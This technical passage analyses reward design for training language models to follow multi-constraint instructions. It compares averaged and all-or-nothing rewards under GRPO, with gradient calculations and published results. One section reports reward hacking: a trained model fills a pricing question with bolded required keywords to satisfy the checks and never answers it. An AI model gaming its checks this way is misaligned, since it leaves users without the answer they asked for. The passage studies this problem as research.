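Suppose an instruction has seven constraints, and one of eight responses satisfies all seven while the others each satisfy six. If the reward is the average over constraints, the best response scores 1/7 higher than the rest. GRPO divides this gap by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, which makes it 3.02. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead makes it only 0.71, if that standard deviation is 0.2. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the gap is 3.02 with GRPO and at least 2 with batch scaling, because the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5 when every reward is either 0 or 1. Switching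 from batch scaling to GRPO therefore makes the gap about four times as large under averaging, but at most about 1.5 times as large under the all-or-nothing reward.

Magnifying a difference of one constraint may help if the difference is real, but if it comes from a judge's mistake, GRPO makes a large update based on that mistake. This would explain why averaging did better for Zhang and colleagues and worse in *Rubrics to Tokens*.

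*ScopeIF* is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because it used GRPO with eight responses and averaging still won every comparison. But its checks were more reliable than most. On constraints that human annotators had labelled, the judge was right 93.5% of the time when it could write a program for each response, for example to extract the titles from a list before counting their words. GRPO may therefore hurt averaging only when the checks are noisy. That fits all three comparisons, but three cases with so many other differences aren't strong evidence. A direct test would try each of two rewards with each of two ways of scaling, using the same dataset and judge throughout.

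The two studies also differ in smaller training settings. Zhang and colleagues' training formula weights each response equally, while the formula in *Rubrics to Tokens* weights each token equally, which gives long responses more influence. Zhang and colleagues also used a small penalty for drift, with a weight of 0.0001, whereas the published settings for *Rubrics to Tokens* list no such weight. The clipping limits in *Rubrics to Tokens* vary by model, but loose clipping didn't cause Llama's collapse, since its limit was slightly tighter than the Qwen models' limits.

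Differences like these can matter more than the choice of reward. Trained with the same all-or-nothing reward on the same data, Qwen2.5-7B gained 3.6 points on IFEval in Zhang and colleagues' run and 10.0 in *Rubrics to Tokens*. Across the nine model and benchmark pairs that both papers report, the gains from this reward differ by 3.1 points on average, while the choice between the two rewards changed scores by an average of 1.3 points in Zhang and colleagues' runs. An effect that small may not carry over when a developer copies the winning reward into a different training set-up.

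### List length and starting ability

The comparisons only partly support the prediction from earlier sections that averaging should help most when constraint lists are long and the model is weak. The calculations there predicted this because an all-or-nothing reward gives a weak model few successes to learn from when lists are long.

*ScopeIF* fits the prediction. Before training, the smaller model satisfied every constraint in only 5.2% of the test instructions, and the larger model in 7.2%. If the training instructions were as hard, and all equally hard, 65% of the smaller model's groups of eight and 55% of the larger model's would have contained no full success. Maverick already met every criterion for about half of the AdvancedIF prompts. At that rate, almost every group of eight would contain a success, so an all-or-nothing reward would usually give the model a signal. He and colleagues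 don't give the group size of their internal training system, but sparsity was probably a minor problem for them.

Within each study, the pattern is less clear. In *ScopeIF*, the larger model started out stronger but gained more from averaging, which led by an average of 3.1 points for that model and 1.1 for the smaller one. In *Rubrics to Tokens*, the all-or-nothing reward had its biggest lead for Llama-3.2-3B, which was the weakest model on IFBench and MulDimIF before training and so should have needed partial credit most. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the lead for averaging was nearly the same for all three models.

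The comparisons also provide little evidence about long lists. The longest are probably those for AdvancedIF's system prompts, which average 9.8 criteria, and on those prompts the all-or-nothing reward scored 5 points higher than the averaged reward. The 9.8 average is for the test prompts, and He and colleagues don't report how many criteria their training prompts had. *ScopeIF* includes instructions with up to twelve constraints but doesn't break down the comparison of rewards by number of constraints. The *RECAST* runs from an earlier section had more than thirteen constraints per instruction but used only the averaged reward. For lists of ten or more constraints, the case for averaging therefore still depends on calculations rather than a controlled comparison.

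### Other forms of partial credit

*ScopeIF* also tests whether its graded scores, which penalise a near miss less than a bad one, work better than counting satisfied constraints. If a response satisfies m of n constraints, its reward is:

R = (m + mean score of the violated constraints) / n

Violated constraints together add less than 1/n, which enforces the limit on graded scores mentioned earlier. A simpler version averages the scores for all the constraints without this limit. The table gives each model's average across the four instruction-level scores.

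| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 32.9 | 34.6 |
| All-or-nothing | 40.2 | 41.3 |
| Averaged, each constraint 0 or 1 | 41.4 | 44.4 |
| Averaged, graded scores without the limit | 42.5 | 44.0 |
| Graded scores with the limit | 43.0 | 46.4 |

Grading without the limit helped the smaller model by about a point and slightly hurt the larger one. Adding the limit improved seven of the eight individual scores, and the best version beat the plain averaged reward on seven of eight and tied on the other. This suggests that credit for near misses is useful for ranking responses that satisfy the same number of constraints, but shouldn't outweigh fully satisfying a constraint. Each version again had only one reported run, and the two graded versions differ by only half a point for the smaller model.

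Even a plain average of the constraint checks can considerably raise how often a model satisfies every constraint. In *ImpRIF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on instructions whose constraints require reasoning, such as one that depends on the result of a calculation. They fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning. In one set of runs, the reward was only the share of constraints satisfied. Instruction-level accuracy on their own test set rose from 36.5% to 48.3% for the 4B model, from 37.2% to 51.2% for the 8B model, and from 42.0% to 55.1% for the 32B model.

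On FollowBench, however, the same stage of training lowered full compliance for all three models, by 2.0, 3.1 and 4.0 points. The share of constraints satisfied fell less, by 0.8, 0.7 and 1.9 points. When Yang and colleagues added a reward for sound reasoning and a bonus for outscoring a stronger model, full compliance returned to within a point of its level after fine-tuning. They didn't train with an all-or-nothing reward, so these runs don't establish whether averaging caused the loss.

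## Which constraints each reward leaves unlearned

The comparisons so far score whole instructions or average over all constraints, so two models with equal scores could fail on different constraints. A small calculation predicts which constraints each reward should leave unlearned, and a few published results by constraint type allow a partial check.

### Where each reward directs learning

Let a model meet constraint k with probability pₖ, independently of the others, and let training adjust each probability through its own logit, ln(pₖ / (1 − pₖ)). A small increase in the logit raises pₖ by pₖ(1 − pₖ) times as much. The gradient for constraint k is the rate at which the expected reward rises with that logit:

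- averaged reward: pₖ(1 − pₖ) / n
- all-or-nothing reward: (1 − pₖ) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Under averaging, the gradient is largest for a constraint that the model meets half the time. It is close to zero for one that the model almost never meets, because there are hardly any successes to reinforce. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the product of the pass rates is the same for every constraint in the instruction, so each constraint's gradient is proportional to its failure rate, 1 − pₖ, and the constraint that fails most often always gets the largest share.

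Take five constraints with pass rates of 90%, 90%, 90%, 50% and 5%.

| Constraint | Averaged: gradient | Share | All-or-nothing: gradient | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three at 90% | 0.018 | 16% | 0.0018 | 6% |
| The one at 50% | 0.050 | 44% | 0.0091 | 29% |
| The one at 5% | 0.0095 | 8% | 0.0173 | 54% |

Under the all-or-nothing reward, the hardest constraint gets 54% of the gradient, but the total gradient is much smaller. Only 1.8% of responses meet all five constraints, so 86% of groups of eight contain no full success and provide no learning signal. Adding five more constraints that the model meets half the time would shrink the product of the pass rates 32-fold. With n constraints, the averaged reward's gradient has a factor of 1/n, but this matters less because GRPO's rescaling cancels it.

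GRPO also limits the advantage of a lone success in a group of eight to 2.65, so in this example the model no longer learns the hardest constraint faster under the all-or-nothing reward than under averaging. The mean rescaled update to that constraint's logit, over all groups of eight, is about 0.04 under the all-or-nothing reward and 0.05 under averaging. The model learns the other constraints far more slowly under the all-or-nothing reward. For the constraint at 50%, the update is about 0.02, compared with 0.3 under averaging.

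Both gradients contain the factor pₖ, so the model can't learn a constraint it never satisfies from either reward, and it learns rarely satisfied constraints slowly. If training follows the averaged gradient, raising the rate at which the model satisfies a constraint from 1% to 50% takes more than four times as long as raising it from 5% to 50%.

With averaging, training eventually shifts to the hardest constraint. Once the language model meets the other four 99% of the time, the hardest constraint's share rises from 8% to 55%. If the language model always meets the other four, each group has at most two reward levels, and GRPO computes the same advantages from either reward. In this model, a hard constraint is therefore learned last under averaging, and it stays unlearned only if training stops too early.

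### Weights and separate normalisation

A constraint's weight multiplies its averaged gradient. Doubling the weight of the hardest constraint raises its share of the total gradient only from 8% to 15%, and reaching 54% would take a weight of 13. Weighting every constraint by 1/pₖ instead makes the gradients proportional to 1 − pₖ. Each constraint then gets the same share as under the all-or-nothing reward, but without the product that shrinks that reward's gradients.

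These weights depend on reliable checks. In the example, the hardest constraint would have a weight of 20. If its check wrongly accepted 5% of violations and wrongly rejected 5% of correct responses, half of the responses it passed would violate the constraint, and each would still earn the full weight. The pass rates also change during training, so the developer would have to keep re-estimating them.

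| Reward | Each at 90% | At 50% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 16% | 44% | 8% |
| Averaged, hardest counted twice | 15% | 41% | 15% |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 14% | 41% | 18% |
| Separate normalisation, very large groups | 19% | 31% | 13% |
| Separate normalisation, groups of eight | 17% | 38% | 10% |
| All-or-nothing, or averaged with weights of 1/pₖ | 6% | 29% | 54% |

GDPO normalises each constraint separately, which divides the constraint's gradient by the standard deviation of its verdicts and leaves a factor of √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)). This favours rarely met constraints slightly more than averaging does. But in 66% of groups of eight, no response meets the hardest constraint, so its verdicts have no variance and it contributes nothing. The share for the mixed reward applies before GRPO rescales each group. After rescaling, mixing has no effect in the 86% of groups where no response meets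 every constraint.

### When constraints share parameters

Every gradient in this model is positive, so no reward makes it worse at any constraint. Real models don't have a separate logit for each constraint, and an update that makes them better at one constraint can make them better or worse at another.

Suppose each update that raises the logit of the 50% constraint by 1 also lowers the logit of the 5% constraint, the hardest one, by ρ. Under averaging, the 5% constraint's logit changes in proportion to 0.0095 − 0.05ρ, which is negative when ρ exceeds 0.19. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the change is proportional to 0.0173 − 0.0091ρ, which is negative only when ρ exceeds 1.9, ten times the threshold under averaging. Training on the average can therefore make a model drop the hardest constraint even when the conflict is mild, much as averaging favoured the policy that ignored the word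 limit in the earlier example.

Shared parameters may also help the model learn a constraint that gets little direct credit. If improving the 50% constraint raises the other logit by 0.2 instead of lowering it, the hardest constraint improves twice as fast under averaging but only about 10% faster under the all-or-nothing reward.

Correlation between verdicts can make a constraint's covariance with the averaged reward negative, as shown earlier, but its covariance with the all-or-nothing reward is never negative. A full success always includes meeting constraint k, so the covariance between that constraint's verdict and the all-or-nothing reward is P × (1 − pₖ), where P is the actual rate of full success. This holds however the constraints are correlated, but the signal still disappears as P approaches zero.

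### Gains by type of constraint

Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues report the results of averaged training for nine categories of constraint, which cover 26 types, all checked by code. Training brought compliance close to the maximum on format and content, punctuation, length, and the required beginnings and endings of responses, but improved compliance with language constraints much less. They suggest that verifiable rewards are better at correcting careless violations than at adding knowledge, which is plausible for models of two and three billion parameters.

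Another possible explanation, based on the gradient calculation, is that the models rarely met language constraints at the start, so averaging gave those constraints little credit early on. A category can also lag because few training prompts include it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the starting pass rates, the number of prompts in each category, and a matching run with the all-or-nothing reward.

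Pyatkin and colleagues report pass rates for each constraint type before and after training with their weighted sum of checks. The training data included the constraints from IFEval (the first four types below) but not those from IFBench (the last four).

| Type | Tülu 3, before | Tülu 3, after | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter case | 82.9 | 92.0 | 93.3 |
| Detectable format | 94.2 | 99.2 | 94.4 |
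| Keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 | 93.2 |
| Length | 68.6 | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 | 67.7 |
| Other formats | 35.2 | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 | 67.0 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 | 71.1 |

Among the four trained constraint types, Tülu improved most on length, followed in order by keywords, letter case and format. The calculation for averaging predicts this order, since the pass rate for length started closest to 50%. But the types with the lowest starting rates also had the most room to improve, so almost any reward that worked would produce the same order.

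The other four types don't fit the model of separate logits. Counting constraints started near 50% and gained only 8 points, while word constraints started at 7% and gained 41. The language model never trained on these exact constraints, so the gains must have come from skills it learned on others. Pyatkin and colleagues designed their training constraints to cover broad skills such as copying, counting and formatting, so a low starting rate on a test constraint doesn't necessarily mean that the model rarely succeeded at the skills behind it.

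A further experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues shows that skills can also carry over within the trained categories. They retrained Tülu with one IFEval category removed at a time. Removing length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while removing letter case or detectable format barely changed it. The model already met most letter-case and format constraints before training, so transfer may explain only part of the result.

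A model that learns one version of a constraint may still fail another. IFEval scores were consistently lower when the training constraints used a different range of numbers from the test, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. An average pass rate for "length" can therefore hide limits that the model hasn't learned to follow.

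### Hard and soft constraints

Guo and colleagues score hard and soft constraints separately when they test their models trained on long lists of constraints. The table shows the percentage of instructions on which a model met every constraint of one kind, averaged over lists of 5, 10 and 15 constraints and the full list.

| Model | Hard, fine-tuned | Hard, after GRPO | Soft, fine-tuned | Soft, after GRPO |
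|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5 | 15.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.0 | 15.8 | 71.1 | 71.1 |

Training with the averaged reward improved compliance with the hard constraints and left average compliance with the soft ones unchanged for both models. Soft compliance fell by 2 to 2.5 points on the shortest lists and rose by 1 to 1.5 on the longest, but these changes amount to only a few instructions.

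The gradient calculation fits this result fairly well. If the full test lists have the same mix of hard and soft constraints as the training data, and each constraint is independent, then the fine-tuned models met about 60% of the individual hard constraints and 93% of the soft ones. At those rates, the averaged gradient is three to four times as large for a hard constraint as for a soft one.

A lenient judge could produce the same pattern. If it accepts many violations of soft constraints, those constraints look nearly solved and the reward does little to improve the model on them. A judge that accepts half of all violations and never rejects a correct response halves the gradient for the constraint it checks. Guo and colleagues found that their filtering model agreed with human experts on 90.1% of constraints, but a judge can miss many violations and still have high agreement, because violations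 are relatively rare.

Soft constraints can also improve without any direct reward. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the all-or-nothing reward on hard constraints alone, and its score on CFBench, which includes soft constraints, rose from 44 to 49. Training on soft constraints alone raised it to 47. Guo and colleagues report a similar transfer in fine-tuning, where models trained on one kind of constraint also beat their baseline on the other. The types of constraint in the training data therefore do not reliably predict which types the model will learn.

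### Unstable progress under averaging

In Zhang and colleagues' accuracy maps of averaged training, accuracy on some problems kept fluctuating until late in the run. The gradient calculation predicts a slow rise for neglected constraints, not large swings. Sampling alone can cause swings. If a model meets each of five constraints 70% of the time, the share it meets varies between responses with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, even if the model doesn't change. Averaging several responses would reduce this variation. The maps also combine all the constraints in a problem, so a model that alternates between failing one constraint and failing another can look the same as one that always fails the same constraint.

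Zhang and colleagues' results with repeated attempts are better evidence that averaging leaves something unlearned. As the number of attempts grew, the model trained with HiR, their replay method, stayed ahead of both the untrained model and the one trained with the averaged reward. Since both trained models had the same starting point, this suggests that a different training method could have taught the model to solve some prompts that averaging left unsolved. But HiR also changes the instructions and selects which failures to replay, so the gap can't be attributed to averaging alone.

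### Missing ability

Some constraints would remain unlearned under either reward because the model can't yet meet them. Pyatkin and colleagues sampled responses from five models and found that most succeeded on the same easy instructions and failed on the same hard ones. The models were trained differently, so their shared failures probably reflect the difficulty of the instructions more than the choice of reward.

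In the table by type, Qwen2.5-7B met 71.1% of the sentence constraints after training with the same form of reward, compared with Tülu's 36.7%. The averaged reward therefore doesn't rule out high compliance with these constraints. Qwen2.5-7B started from a base model and could reason before answering, with up to 10,240 tokens per response instead of Tülu's 2,048. Tülu's remaining failures could come from a lack of ability, less room to reason, or other differences in training.

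Filtering can make a learnable constraint look impossible. Under the same assumptions as before, Zeng and colleagues' pilot filter would have a 48% chance of removing a prompt like the five-constraint example, where 1.8% of responses succeed. Training would then lose that prompt's hardest constraint and its four easier ones. Researchers who use such filters should record which constraints are removed, since a type that appears mainly in difficult prompts could almost disappear from the data.

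### Requirements without a check

The request itself usually has no check, so it contributes no gradient however the constraints are combined. Training changes how well the model answers the request only through parameters that also affect whether it meets the checked constraints. If meeting those constraints makes the answer worse, the reward does not counteract the decline.

In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a prompt asks how much a flower shop should reduce its prices to maximise profit, and requires at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted sections. The trained model writes the required keywords over and over in bold and never solves the problem. Averaging and the all-or-nothing reward would both encourage this, because the response can meet all four constraints.

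Their remedy adds a score from a preference model, which estimates how good people would find a response. When the reward from the constraint checks, V, is above zero, the final reward is V + 1 if the preference score exceeds a threshold and V − 0.5 otherwise. If each constraint is worth one point, the string of keywords, which meets all four constraints, earns 3.5. A useful answer earns 4 if it meets three constraints and 3 if it meets two. Answering the request is therefore worth one and a half constraints, so a model could still gain by giving up on the answer if that let it meet two more.

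| Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| With the preference score | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

Adding the preference score restored most of the lost response quality but removed about half of the gain on IFEval and three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. Shorter training may explain some of this difference, since the run with the preference score used eight responses per prompt for 1,100 steps, while the main recipe used sixteen for about 2,000 steps. Even so, the result suggests that part of the higher compliance came from the model neglecting the request.

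### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would train the same model on the same prompts with each reward, several times, and record the pass rate of every constraint throughout. It would also measure each constraint alone, before and after training, and use a separate judge to score the answer to the request. The patterns would help to separate the causes:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
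| Low pass rate alone and in lists, under both rewards | Missing ability, or a faulty check |
| High pass rate alone but low in lists, under both rewards | Competition between constraints |
| Rises under one reward but not the other | The choice of reward |
| Falls while the total reward rises | Constraint dropping |
| All constraints improve but the answer gets worse | No check on the request |

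The effect of a constraint's starting pass rate should differ between the two rewards. Under averaging, the logits of constraints met about half the time should rise fastest at first. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the logits of the constraints met least often should rise fastest, provided that some groups contain full successes. The test should therefore include constraints with starting pass rates of around 5%, 50% and 90%, and put each of them in both short and long lists.

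In Guo and colleagues' test set, each longer list contains all the constraints from the shorter one, so researchers could track a constraint's pass rate as the list grows and see when it begins to fall. Recording the verdicts for each pair of constraints would show whether meeting one makes failing the other more likely.

The test would need many responses for each type of constraint. Detecting a difference of five percentage points near a pass rate of 50% takes about 1,600 independent responses per run, and measuring the variation between runs requires several runs. Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder. If it fails a constraint 100 times out of 100, its true pass rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, about one in five groups of eight responses would include a success.

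Attention patterns, which indicate how much a model draws on each part of the prompt, are not a substitute for pass rates, because researchers have interpreted them in opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues treat greater attention to the words of a constraint as a sign that training has worked. Zeng and colleagues, however, found less attention to the constraints in their better model and concluded that it had internalised the skill of following them.
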